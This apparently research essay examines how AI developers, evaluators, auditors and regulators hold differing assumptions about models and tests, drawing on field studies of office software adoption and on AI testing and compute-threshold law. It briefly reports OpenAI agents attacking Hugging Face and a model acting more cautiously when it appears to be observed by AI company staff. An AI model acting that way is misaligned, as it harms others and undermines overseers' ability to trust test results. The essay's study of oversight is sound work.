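# Mismatched mental models of AI systems among developers, evaluators and regulators

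## Who checks an AI model, and what each group must assume about it

An AI model is a large network of numbers that a company, called the developer, trains on text, images and other data until it can write, program or carry out tasks. The developer usually offers the model inside a larger system that also includes instructions, tools, filters that block some requests and the interface people type into. Several groups help check that the system is safe. Engineers build the model, and a safety team works beside them. Evaluators test what it can do and how it behaves, auditors check the company or its systems against stated criteria, and regulators write and enforce the rules. Oversight means deciding what to check, checking it, interpreting the results and acting on them.

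No group sees everything, so each has to make assumptions about what the model is, what a test of it shows and how people will use it. Researchers who study organisations have long suspected that groups run into trouble when they make different assumptions without noticing. If they are right, oversight of AI could fail even if every group does its own job well.

### What each group sees

Engineers see the most of a model. They watch training runs live, handle the model's intermediate versions (checkpoints), and hear what colleagues say about both. They also use unfinished models in their own work and learn things that formal tests miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that OpenAI's existing pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests based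 on what it had learned.

The safety team works for the same company as the engineers. It reads test transcripts and monitoring records, and it may write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a model is safe enough for a particular use. Its members can ask an engineer directly what a strange result means, but they also have to work to the engineers' launch dates.

What outside evaluators can see depends on their agreement with the developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent testing group, access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and non-public information about how the companies use and monitor AI. SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology, had access to two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5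 for eight days in April 2026. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit's staff get six weeks on site with a handful of models, selected internal tests, many old transcripts and safety-case documents. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. AI Law Wiki (2026) recorded that a government evaluator, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release.

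Auditors are the newest group, and their job is still vaguely defined. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, including governance records and interviews with staff as well as the model. But no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that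 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and there is no deadline for completing the audits.

Regulators usually have the least direct contact with the model. They work largely from legal filings, company reports and other people's test results, and they must define in legal language what counts as a model.

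### Four steps, and how differing assumptions could spoil them

A regulator who thinks of a model as a finished product will ask for tests of the finished product, but the engineers know that the model was in use inside the company long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) discusses the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked a site for sharing AI models. It argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the trouble, which arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole.

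It also matters who writes the list of what to test. OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to follow (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Regulators have their own lists, and the available tests may not match them. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, with the risks named in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It found no questions on a model's ability to do AI research or to replicate and improve itself, while 81% of the capability questions were about handling several kinds of media. An official who heard that a developer had "run the benchmarks" could easily assume that they covered the Code's risks much better than this.

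People can misunderstand how hard a tester tried and exactly what was tested. Testers use the word elicitation for the prompts, tools and other help they use to draw out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR on certain agentic tasks where differences in elicitation affected results much more than differences between model versions. Safety filters can also affect results. OpenAI's biological content filter was off throughout SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5, which is sensible if the aim is to measure the model's knowledge but reveals little about what a member of the public could get from the filtered product. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. If the evaluator believes the test is of the bare model and the safety team believes it is of the product, even a perfectly run test can answer the wrong question.

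I expect the most trouble in interpreting the result, because the same number means different things to different readers.

A higher score can mean better average performance or mastery of particular skills that the researchers chose in advance, depending on which theory of measurement in *Position* (2025) is used. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes capability (what a system can do) from propensity (what it tends to do), and readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticizes companies for usually not explaining why they think their results indicate safety.

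Finally, someone has to decide whether to release the model, delay it, restrict it or impose a penalty. An executive may take a good result as permission to launch when the evaluator meant only that a week of testing found nothing alarming. A regulator may treat an audit as a lasting certificate, although Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes also testing whether the decision-maker understands the decision's purpose, its impact and the consequences if it is wrong. The idea is at an early stage, and one worked case still lacks both the claim about the decision-maker and the argument for it.

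### Frames, mismatches and inconsistencies

The vocabulary for these differences comes from research on office software. *Technological Frames* (Orlikowski and Gash, 1993) uses "technological frame" to mean the assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people in an organisation use to understand a technology. A mental model is one person's working picture of how something behaves, and a frame is the part of that picture a group shares, usually because its members trained together, work together or talk a lot. Members can disagree about many things and still share a frame if their core ideas about the technology are similar.

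Orlikowski and Gash sorted what they heard in some ninety interviews, at a consulting firm that was installing the program Lotus Notes, into three domains:

- **What the technology is.** For AI, is "the model" the bare network, or the product with its filters and tools?
- **Why the organisation adopted it.** Did the developer build the model, or commission the test, to learn something, to win customers or to satisfy a rule?
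- **How people use it from day to day, and with what consequences.** Will the model answer questions in a chat window, or run for days with access to a company's computers?

The domains are a useful checklist, but they came from one firm. Before the interviews, Orlikowski and Gash drew up seven categories from the literature, and only two of them appeared in the interviews. They concluded that researchers should study frames in each setting instead of assuming them in advance. Interviews with AI evaluators might well produce a different list.

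A mismatch, which Orlikowski and Gash call incongruence, is an important difference between two groups' frames on the same point. In one of their examples, technologists believe a database is highly adaptable, while users, who see only one fixed screen, believe it is rigid. Both beliefs are reasonable given what each group sees. An engineer who has watched a model improve with better tools and a regulator who has used it only in a chat window are in a similar position.

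Orlikowski and Gash require only that groups have the same categories in mind and fill them in similar ways, so matching frames need not be identical. A regulator may know nothing about how engineers schedule a training run, but if the regulator and the evaluator both think to ask whether the filters were on, and both understand the answer, their frames match on that point. Complete agreement would be undesirable, since people who share all their assumptions are bad at checking one another.

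An inconsistency is a contradiction within one group's frame. Orlikowski and Gash give the example of colleagues who believe a conferencing program will make them collaborate more, while each expects somebody else to do the typing. A safety team would have the same problem if it believed that tests cannot prove a model safe, but cited a good test result as its reason for release.

### What else could look like a mismatch

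Orlikowski and Gash expected mismatches to lead to difficulty and conflict. After a failure, it is easy to mistake several other problems for a mismatch and wrongly count them as support for this prediction.

In a shared error, all the groups hold the same false assumption. Suppose engineers, evaluators and regulators all believe that a model behaves the same way whoever is asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce researchers changed the identity they presented to a model and kept the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when the user was presented as an employee of an AI company. The groups would all be wrong, and no mismatch between them would reveal the mistake. Getting them to agree more would make them more confident without correcting it.

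Ignorance is different from having a mismatched mental model. A legislator who has never heard of elicitation has no competing idea of what it means, so a short explanation may be enough.

Groups can also lack information because someone withholds it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher's complaint that none of OpenAI's outside assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Governments withhold information too. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish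 its framework for vetting new models. Two groups with matching frames can still reach different conclusions if one has less evidence. Secrecy can also cause their frames to diverge over time, so the effects of withheld information and mismatched frames are hard to separate.

The last problem is conflict of interest. An employee whose bonus depends on a launch may understand a worrying result exactly as the evaluator does and still play it down. Better mutual understanding would do little to change that incentive. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose conditions include a ban on payment that depends on an evaluator's findings.

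### Three questions to put to any case

1. **Did anyone record the differing assumptions before the outcome?** People who know how a story ended can always find a misunderstanding in it. Test plans, minutes and emails from the time are much better evidence than interviews afterwards. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, which is the sort of record an investigator would want.

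2. **Did the groups differ, or did they share the error?** If all of them believed the same false thing, the case is evidence for independent checking and offers no support to the idea that mismatch did the harm.

3. **Would incentives, secrecy or lack of staff explain the outcome equally well?** Shortage of time belongs here too. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists less than a week for outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. An evaluator who misses a flaw on that schedule may have had excellent assumptions and too few days.

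### An invented example

Suppose an engineer gives a new model 40 tries at tasks that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the model succeeds at none of them. The engineer writes in a summary, "The model failed the dangerous-capability test." This example is invented for illustration.

The engineer reads the sentence as describing Tuesday's set-up, which was a first run with a simple prompt and no tools. Having seen models do far better with tools and improved prompts, the engineer concludes that the team should run the test again properly.

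The evaluator receives the summary without those details. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) warns that a failure in performance does not necessarily mean that the underlying competence is absent. But when a model fails a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator concludes that it lacks the ability and spends the few available days on something else.

Evaluators also need many trials before a lack of successes is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a statistical test in which the evaluator picks a success rate that would be worrying, runs independent trials and counts the successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 40 trials, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would still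 score zero in about one test out of twenty. To rule out a success rate of 1% with 95% confidence, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row. Even then, the result would hold only for the prompt used and for the model without tools.

The regulator reads the sentence in a filing and concludes that the model is dangerous because it failed a test with "dangerous" in its name. The regulator is assuming that the test works like a car crash test or a restaurant inspection, where failing means something is unsafe. The regulator therefore moves to stop the model's release, while the evaluator has just stopped worrying about the model because of the same result.

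A longer sentence would have prevented most of this misunderstanding: "An early version of the model, without tools and with its filters off, completed none of the tasks in 40 tries." The engineer could write that and the regulator could understand it without either having to learn the other's field.

The three questions still apply. The engineer's notes from Tuesday would show that the assumptions differed before anything went wrong. Even so, all three people might share an error, such as believing that the 40 tries resemble real attacks. If the company had deleted the words "without tools" to protect a launch on Friday, secrecy and incentives would explain the evaluator's mistake at least as well as any difference in frames.

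## Field studies of groups that understood one technology differently

The idea that mismatched frames cause trouble comes mostly from researchers who spent time in a company while it installed new software. They interviewed the people who had chosen the software and the people who had to use it, compared what each group believed, and observed the results. These studies describe mismatches in detail, and much of the later argument that mismatches do harm is based on them. But they are not about AI, and few concern people who check other people's work.

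### Lotus Notes at a consulting firm

The firm that Orlikowski and Gash studied, which they call Alpha, had more than 10,000 employees and a strict "up or out" career ladder, on which consultants either won promotion or left. Alpha had bought all its consultants Lotus Notes, a program that combined email with shared databases and online discussions. Its chief information officer hoped that Notes would stop offices from repeatedly solving the same client problem without telling each other.

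The fieldwork took place in one large office from February to June 1991, beginning before Notes arrived there. It included 91 interviews of about an hour each. Fifty-nine were with users, from secretaries up to principals (the most senior consultants), and 32 were with the technologists who chose, installed and supported the program. The fieldwork also included observations of meetings and training classes. A dial-up link to the office's server showed which databases people were using, a valuable check because people's accounts of how they use software are often wrong.

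To find the frames, Orlikowski and Gash first sorted the material by group and picked out statements and actions that reflected assumptions, expectations or knowledge about Notes. They developed categories from each group's material, compared them across groups, and then recoded everything under the themes the groups shared, which became their three domains. Managers and junior consultants thought surprisingly alike despite their difference in rank, and the big gap was between technologists and users.

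The technologists saw Notes as a tool for groups, while users saw it as a tool for one person's work because they compared it with older programs. The chief information officer decided within an hour that it was a breakthrough, tried it for two days, and had his staff install it as fast as they could, with no pilot and no formal plan. The staff had doubts at first but came to agree with him. Even a year after the purchase, users had heard almost nothing about it. One had learned about it from the *Wall Street Journal*. Others guessed that it was a new version of the spreadsheet 1-2-3, or "big email".

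The technologists and users also disagreed about why Alpha had bought Notes. The technologists expected it to transform the way the firm served its clients. Users expected to save a little time, and one manager predicted that Notes would do to fax what fax had done to telex. Some principals doubted that it would help at all, since their business depended on personal relationships.

The technologists and users differed most over daily use. The technologists kept training to a minimum because they were short of staff, believed that consultants hated classes, and thought the program was easy. "People are smart, they'll figure out what to do," the chief information officer said. They also assumed that the firm's existing confidentiality rules would cover the new databases. Users found the training too basic to be useful. They worried about who could see client information, whether a colleague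 in another city would rely on a memo that its author had since withdrawn, and whether a court could subpoena the files. A senior technology manager was unaware that users cared about security.

In the first months, users mostly treated Notes as email and transferred some files with it. Most did not use it to share expertise, although the technologists actively used their own discussion databases.

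The technologists promised to change the business, but when the interviewer asked how they would judge success, they counted installations: 6,000 users, 100 servers and about 200 databases. Orlikowski and Gash think this happened because Alpha judged its technologists on whether the technology ran. An AI safety team would be similarly inconsistent if it said its evaluations protect the public but reported only how many it had completed.

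The mismatch probably contributed to the disappointing result, since people rarely use a feature they have never heard of. But Alpha's consultants had other reasons to ignore Notes. They had to bill hours to clients, and one manager had already worked 600 hours of overtime that year. They were also competing with each other for promotion, so a consultant who understood Notes perfectly might still have kept valuable knowledge private. And many users didn't know what Notes was, rather than holding a conflicting belief about it, and a good explanation might have fixed that.

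Orlikowski and Gash had no office with better training to compare with this one, and they were mainly trying to show that their concept could explain events. They acknowledge that they saw only early use. They expected first impressions to last, but five months was too short to test that.

### The studies that followed

Their paper was often cited, but few researchers repeated the work. For *Making Sense of Technological Frames* (2004), Davidson and Pai searched a citation index and found 52 papers that cited the earlier paper, only five of which had analyzed frames. They found three more such studies in other databases. The settings included the London insurance market, a telecommunications company retraining its programmers, and a bank replacing its email. All eight were case studies that relied heavily on interviews, and six described frames at a single point in time.

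Two of the eight studies used quantitative measures. Shaw and colleagues studied computer support at an elevator company in 1997 and proposed that mismatched frames made users dissatisfied with it. They quantified satisfaction but not the frames, and Davidson and Pai judged that the analysis did not support the causal claim. In 1994, Sahay and colleagues had measured how much experts and users differed in their views of a mapping system's problems, but they did not connect the difference to any outcome. Neither study established whether mismatch leads to bad results, and satisfaction with computer support is in any case very different from safety.

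Davidson and Pai point out that nobody had critically examined the assumption that mismatch is necessarily harmful. Yet they conclude that the importance of mismatch was by then established and researchers should move on to new topics. This seems premature, because the studies had established that groups often see a technology differently, which is much easier to show than that the difference did any damage.

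The choice of sites further weakens the evidence from these case studies. A researcher who looks only at troubled projects can't learn what caused the trouble. Davidson and Pai rightly remark that troubled software projects are so common that researchers should have no difficulty finding places where mismatch abounds. But if eight in ten troubled projects contained a serious mismatch, and eight in ten smooth projects did too, mismatch wouldn't predict trouble. The case studies give examples of mismatch in troubled projects but almost no information about how often it occurs in smooth ones.

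### Mismatches that are hard to see

Some mismatches are invisible until people start using the technology. In a 2002 study, Davidson followed an insurance company as it planned and piloted an information system for its sales staff. While the company was designing and installing the system, neither the developers nor the users gave much thought to how it would change daily work. Once people were using it, that question mattered a great deal to the users, and it became clear that they and the developers had been making different assumptions.

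If this is typical, asking everyone to list their assumptions before launch will miss some important ones, because people can't report a view on a question they haven't yet considered. A developer and a regulator could agree on every term in a test plan and still discover, once the developer's own staff started using the model, that they disagreed about what counts as releasing it.

Groups that first understand a technology in similar ways can also come to understand it differently. *Inconsistent and Incongruent Frames During IT-enabled Change* (Young, Mathiassen and Davidson, 2016) describes a study by Mazmanian of two groups in one organisation that at first had similar ideas about mobile devices. One group came to see the devices as a stressful intrusion into personal time, while the other felt that they freed up time.

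Davidson's study is better evidence than most because it combined interviews about the past with project documents and on-site observation as events unfolded. Studies that rely on interviews alone are weaker because people's current beliefs affect how they remember their old ones. Even so, the case can be read in more than one way. Young and colleagues, who did their research at the phone company VoiceTech, stress that the leaders of the insurance project swung between doing "big things" with technology and looking for quick, cheap wins. On this reading, the trouble came partly from inconsistency within one group. Davidson worked on both accounts, so the two readings may well be compatible, but it is hard to say how much of the trouble each explains.

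In Khoo's 2001 study of a digital library for teaching earth science, one community pictured a library that happened to be digital, while another pictured a digital artifact that served as a library. In an ordinary mismatch, two groups interpret the same facts differently. Khoo suggested that some differences go deeper, and he called these cases incommensurability. People can't express the concepts of one frame in the terms of the other, so the groups don't agree on what the facts are.

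If an evaluator and a regulator disagree about whether an AI model passed a test, they have a mismatch that they can settle by looking up the pass mark. But suppose the regulator thinks dangerousness is a fixed property of a model, while the evaluator thinks it exists only for a given set of tools, safeguards and users. Only the regulator would then regard "Is this model dangerous?" as a complete question. They would have to build some common vocabulary before an explanation could help. It is unclear how often this happens in practice, since Khoo based the idea on one project.

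### False records in a fire service

The field study closest to oversight is *Technological Frame Incongruence, Diffusion, and Noncompliance* (Sobreperez, 2008), conducted in a county fire and rescue service in the United Kingdom in 2004 and 2005. It examined the electronic report that an officer completes after every incident, which records details such as the cause of the fire, how fast it spread and when the crew arrived. A local office summarised the reports for managers and for the Office of the Deputy Prime Minister, a government department. National funding and policy decisions drew on the published figures, so officials were relying on reports written by the people whose performance the reports measured.

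Sobreperez held 24 group interviews with crews of 8 to 15 and spoke to data staff, 11 managers, and county and national statisticians. She watched firefighters enter data and asked why they answered as they did.

The firefighters spoke frankly about errors in their reports. "The report I saw was not the fire I went to," one said. They recorded early arrival times to meet targets, and they preferred to give the cause of a fire as "unknown" because "arson" meant dealing with the police. Sometimes they asked for equipment they might need and later described the fire as though they had needed it. One had never seen anybody log out and back in under their own password, so the name on an entry did not reliably show who had written it. Other errors came from the form, which was due before the crew's debriefing and had no place to record actions that broke the guidelines.

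The local statisticians never met the fire crews. They believed that the crews recorded incidents accurately and at once, on a form that left no room for ambiguity, and that everyone used their own login. A senior officer was sure that the crews took great care, since courts sometimes relied on the reports.

The false entries had simpler causes than mismatched frames. Firefighters falsified arrival times because they had targets to meet, and they avoided the word "arson" because using it made more work for them. Explaining the purpose of the statistics more clearly would not have removed either incentive.

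A mismatch may help to explain why the errors survived, since statisticians who misunderstood how crews produced the records had little reason to check them. But Sobreperez also writes that statisticians and senior officers accepted information they knew to be inaccurate, and that managers seemed content as long as the data arrived. Every senior officer had once been a firefighter and may have known how crews produced the records. If they did know, the service needed somebody willing to act on that knowledge more than it needed a better shared understanding.

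Power also affects how groups understand a technology and what they say about it. The firefighters had the least say over the form, so they changed what they wrote in it. Davidson and Pai found that beliefs and politics were closely linked in the studies they reviewed, with dominant groups often shaping how others came to understand a technology. A weaker group may also repeat the stronger group's view because that is safer. For example, an AI evaluator who depends on a developer for access might describe a test in the developer's terms without believing them, and an interviewer would then wrongly record that the two shared a frame.

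Sobreperez does not count the false entries. The service's control room kept its own log of arrival times, which would have been a good check on the crews' reports, but the study does not compare the two. She also chose her quotations to bring out the groups' differing attitudes, and took them from interviews for an earlier project on rule-breaking. So we can't tell from this case how common false entries were, or whether any funding decision went wrong because of them.

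The records looked good to the statisticians from a distance, which is worrying for AI because regulators who read developers' incident reports and test summaries are in much the same position. They can believe a form is accurate because it has precise fields and a named author, even when the people filling it in know otherwise.

### Disagreement inside each group

Unlike most studies of frames, *Unpacking construction site digitalization* (2021) does not treat each group as though it had one view. It draws on 23 interviews about a web-based system that a Swedish maker of prefabricated houses introduced in 2017, after high error rates on its building sites. Subcontractors had sometimes worked from outdated drawings, and the system was supposed to give everyone the latest ones.

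The developers at headquarters disagreed about the quick launch. Some saw it as a way to learn what worked, while others thought it had produced a system with technical faults. Several expected a better system, based on 3D models, to replace it soon. Regional managers seemed unaware of this and were trying to persuade subcontractors to use the current system while still learning it themselves. Among the subcontractors, an electrician still recorded working hours with pencil and paper, whereas the head of a carpentry firm had used better systems elsewhere and found this one messy. Two of the eight subcontractors apparently had no access to it. Most people on site kept phoning and emailing.

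The study argues that the disagreement at headquarters spread outwards. The developers had never settled what the launch was for, so they gave too little training to the regional staff, who then had to train and motivate everybody else. This is plausible, and it would matter for AI oversight, because an outside evaluator can't simply adopt the developer's understanding of a model if the developer's engineers and safety team have different ones.

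But some of the obstacles had little to do with how people understood the system. One carpenter complained that drawings were hard to read on a phone, and said that at minus 20 degrees he would rather call the office. The study describes how people used the system but does not report whether it reduced errors on site, which was its purpose.

Most of this research leaves out oversight. *A Cognitive Method for Comparing and Elaborating on Technology Frames* (Ghobadi and Mathiassen, 2023) sorts studies that compare groups' frames into work on developing, installing and adopting technology, with no category for inspecting it or keeping it safe. Poor adoption is a doubtful proxy for failed oversight because it is so easy to see. Managers notice when nobody logs in, and staff can report problems. If an evaluator and a developer misunderstand each other and miss a dangerous ability, there may be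 no sign of it until somebody uses that ability.

### Trouble without a mismatch, and mismatch without trouble

Projects can also go badly when the groups agree. In *Dominant Technological Discourses in Action*, Rose and Kræmmergaard followed a Danish manufacturer they call Omega from 1996 to 2001 as it installed SAP, a software package that runs sales, production and finance from one central database. At the start, managers, technical staff and users widely thought of this as an ordinary computer project that the company could plan in advance, finish, and hand over to the IT department. Only a few people, including the first project manager, saw early on that it was really about changing the business.

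The system went live on schedule in January 1997. In the first three months, staff entered wrong data, orders piled up and deliveries ran late. Omega made its first ever loss that year, and the managing director publicly blamed half of it on SAP. Technologists and users mostly shared the same error, rather than being divided as they were at Alpha.

By late 1997 most people at Omega described the SAP project as a programme of organisational change, and the project manager counted it a success because the company had learned where its weaknesses were. Judged as an ordinary computer project, it had failed, and Rose and Kræmmergaard suggest that the organisational-change view took over partly because it was more comfortable.

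Any study that begins after a project is in trouble risks mistaking the effects of failure for its causes. A researcher who arrived at Omega in late 1997, for example, would have recorded beliefs that the failure had helped to produce. Rose and Kræmmergaard also object to assigning one frame to each group, because people at Omega moved between different ways of talking about the project. Colleagues complained that the first project manager told them one thing and the steering committee another.

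In other cases, groups had different frames and the difference did no obvious harm. Young and colleagues cite research by Hsu on a company seeking a security certificate, where the mismatch prompted people to think about why they needed the certificate and where the project should go. They also cite Yeow and Sia, who argue that a mismatch is not a problem in itself if it leads people to negotiate. Ghobadi and Mathiassen report mixed results, with some studies finding that differences were rewarding when managers stayed away from political contests.

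A convincing test would need many projects that were not chosen because they had problems. Researchers would record each group's frame at the start and again once people were using the technology, then check whether projects with larger mismatches went wrong more often than similar projects with smaller ones. None of the studies above does this, and Olesen's *Implications of dominant technological frames over a longitudinal period* (2014) points out that most research on information systems in organisations has looked at one specific system. AI companies now release models often enough to make such a study feasible. Before each round of testing, the engineers, evaluators and regulator could separately write down what they thought the test covered and what a good result would allow the company to do. After a few dozen releases, someone could check whether testing missed serious problems more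 often in the rounds with the widest disagreements.

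## Surveys and interviews on what AI groups assume

Research on AI has mostly been simpler than the field studies of office software. Researchers have asked people who build AI, test it or work on policy what they think AI is and what they think a test score means. They usually spoke to each person once and did not follow any model through a release to see whether differences of opinion mattered. Their work can show that groups assume different things, but not that oversight suffers as a result.

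### What counts as AI

In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) used 2019 data to check whether AI researchers and policymakers meant the same thing by "AI". They classified definitions using a scheme from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In this scheme, a definition can be about thinking or behaviour, and it can compare the machine with humans or with an ideal, such as correct reasoning or reaching a goal efficiently. For example, defining AI as the imitation of human intelligence compares it with humans, while defining it as a system that acts to achieve specific goals compares it with an ideal.

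Krafft and colleagues surveyed 86 researchers, and 66% chose a category based on ideal thought or behaviour as the most important for characterising AI. In an earlier survey of 98 people, only 18 wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions described ideal thought or behaviour. The team also examined 40 policy documents and found that 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

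The difference between researchers and policy documents is smaller than it appears. A third of the researchers also preferred a comparison with humans. The policy documents came from companies and non-profits as well as governments, so they are a poor guide to what regulators think. One of the survey's sample definitions of the ideal kind, which researchers preferred, came from the European Commission, while the sample about human-like thought came from the phone company Deutsche Telekom. Policy documents are also often compromises that no contributor would have written alone, whereas a survey answer is one person's opinion.

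The answers about particular machines matter more for oversight. Of the 98 researchers, 80% agreed at least somewhat that automatic number-plate readers are AI, and 74% said the same of software that compares police booking photos. Earlier research on city technology policy found that government employees did not think of either as AI. An official with this view could, in good faith, leave a number-plate reader off a list of the city's AI systems. Krafft and colleagues don't report a case where this mismatch led to a missed check.

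They worried that officials who pictured human-like machines would focus on hypothetical future technology and neglect the systems already in use. That worry made sense in 2019 but is now badly outdated, because programs that converse and write much as people do have become ordinary products. A comparison with humans now describes some existing systems as well as imaginary ones.

### Whether AI is a tool or a mind

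A more recent project covers the arrival of chatbots. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, held 57 interviews, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 44 people who work with AI. They also used software to sort about 370,000 newspaper articles and 1.4 million Twitter posts into topics, and asked the interviewees about them. They call these topics frames, a much looser use of the word than Orlikowski and Gash's. A topic such as "Surgery" or "Chips" shows what people write about but not what any group believes.

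The interviews revealed three ongoing disputes. One is about how AI gets its abilities. Some people think experts build them in, and others think they emerge when a company adds more data and computing power. Data scientists who suspect the latter may be uneasy about it. One interviewee, Diana, for example, complained that nobody could evaluate large language models "with hard science".

This dispute could easily affect what a checker asks for. If engineers wrote the behaviour in, their design documents should explain it, but if training produced it, the engineers may not know what the model will do either, so the checker needs tests.

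People also disagree about whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind. "To me, it's still a tool," Sergio said in 2023. Raymond preferred to call it an "early proto-entity". Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI company, thought it was misleading to compare a model to a person or to talk about it as a single character, because it contains something like ten million personalities and probably has no overarching goal.

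Evaluators who think of a model as a tool will look for defects, while those who think it may have aims must also consider whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. On Ryan's view, good behaviour from one of the model's personalities might be only weak evidence of how the next will behave. Anthis and colleagues did not ask how these beliefs affect testing, but the beliefs probably have some effect.

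The last dispute, over whether to speed AI up or slow it down, is partly about values, so a better explanation of the technology might not settle it. Two people can understand a model the same way and still disagree about whether the benefits are worth the risk.

All three disputes took place among AI professionals, so developers had no single frame that a regulator's could match. Some people were also inconsistent. Simon, who sold AI customer-service tools, said no one had full accountability for systems that people assemble from "bits on bits on bits on bits", but he also said a computer is only as biased as the data that goes into it, which puts the responsibility in one place. When the interviewers raised hard trade-offs, such as fairness against accuracy, people consistently said somebody else should decide. Marco, who had a senior job in AI policy, described his role as laying out the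 options and leaving the choice to others.

One interview connects these beliefs with a failure of governance. Paul had sat on a large international organisation's AI ethics committee, which broke up without agreeing on any standard. By his account, the members got stuck because they could not make AI into a moral agent, and he thought they could have agreed on some basics anyway. This is one frustrated member's recollection, and the committee may have stalled for other reasons.

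Anthis and colleagues recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn events. The group included one lawyer and one diplomat, but no set of auditors or regulators to compare with the rest. The interviews ended in 2023, before long-running AI agents became common, so views may have changed a lot since. The researchers also did not try to measure the effects of the disputes.

### What the law calls a model

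Legislators need a definition that a company can apply before anyone has tested the model. In both the European Union and California, they rely heavily on training compute, the number of basic arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers companies whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be above the EU's threshold and below California's.

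Neither government thinks compute is all that matters. The text of the Californian law, in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), includes a warning that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The law also has a less demanding transparency report for frontier developers that make under $500 million, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

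Deciding when a changed model becomes a new one is harder. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects most modifications to fall below this threshold. The underlying test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and Slaughter and May describe the one-third figure as an indicative criterion. If the company can't know or estimate the original compute of a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

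One odd result is that a company's legal position can depend on what it knows about the original model, even when the modified model is identical. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ operations and another company uses 1.5 × 10²⁵ to modify it. That is a quarter of the original, so the company is under the limit, even though the same compute would trigger the EU's presumption for a model trained from scratch. But if the company could not know or estimate the original figure, its limit would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, and the same work would far exceed it.

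Engineers work with something much less stable than the "model" in these rules. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) collected published test results and found the same model under names such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The number in a name may or may not show which version the testers used. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had to give each size and variant of a model its own row in their data.

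A company could give a model a web browser, a place to run code and ten pages of new instructions without using any training compute, so these changes would not count towards the one-third limit. An engineer might reasonably call the result a very different system, while a lawyer could reasonably say that the model was the same.

Two California AI laws refer to different objects. According to CalMatters' bill summary, an earlier law requires developers to document the training data for a generative AI "system or service", and to do so again after a "substantial modification". SB 53 is about the safety of a "foundation model". This difference may be deliberate because the laws have different purposes, but a company could easily have to report on a system or service under the earlier law and a foundation model under SB 53.

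Legal definitions are weak evidence of what officials believe. Lawyers write them for courts to apply, and an official may know that access to a browser changes what a model can do. But the definitions affect what companies report, and an official who sees only those reports may come to think of the model as the law describes it.

### What a score means to the people who use it

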